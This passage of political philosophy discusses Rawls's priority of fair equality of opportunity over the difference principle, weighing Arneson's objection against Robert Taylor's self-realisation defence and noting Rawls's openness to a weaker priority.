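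Rawls can accept that talent is unearned and still let it count, because he justifies this by its benefits to everyone, not by desert. The difference principle limits how much extra the more gifted may earn, so the principle of opportunity does not have to address unequal talent on its own. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency if a society applies both principles, but a bank that adopts only the principle of opportunity cannot rely on it.

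Arneson's objection is stronger against Rawls's strict priority for fair equality of opportunity. Suppose a government can either fund scholarships that give gifted poor children an equal chance of top careers or raise the wages of the least skilled workers. Strict priority requires the scholarships, no matter how large the raise would be. The money then goes to people who were already lucky in their talents, while those with neither money nor talent get nothing.

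Defenders such as the political theorist Robert Taylor base the priority on self-realisation, which was also Rawls's main reason for the principle. If they are right, extra income cannot make up for being shut out of skilled and responsible work. But self-realisation is a reason to value opportunities for people who could use them, and the least talented may have no prospect of those careers under either policy. The defence also assumes that self-realisation outweighs any amount of income, which is hard to believe of people who struggle to pay for food.

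Rawls allows unequal opportunities when they improve the opportunities of those with the fewest, but this exception does not cover higher wages. In his 2001 restatement, he acknowledged that some critics preferred a weaker priority or a weaker principle, and said he did not know which was best. Under a weaker priority, the government could weigh how much the scholarships would equalise children's chances against how much the raise would improve workers' lives.
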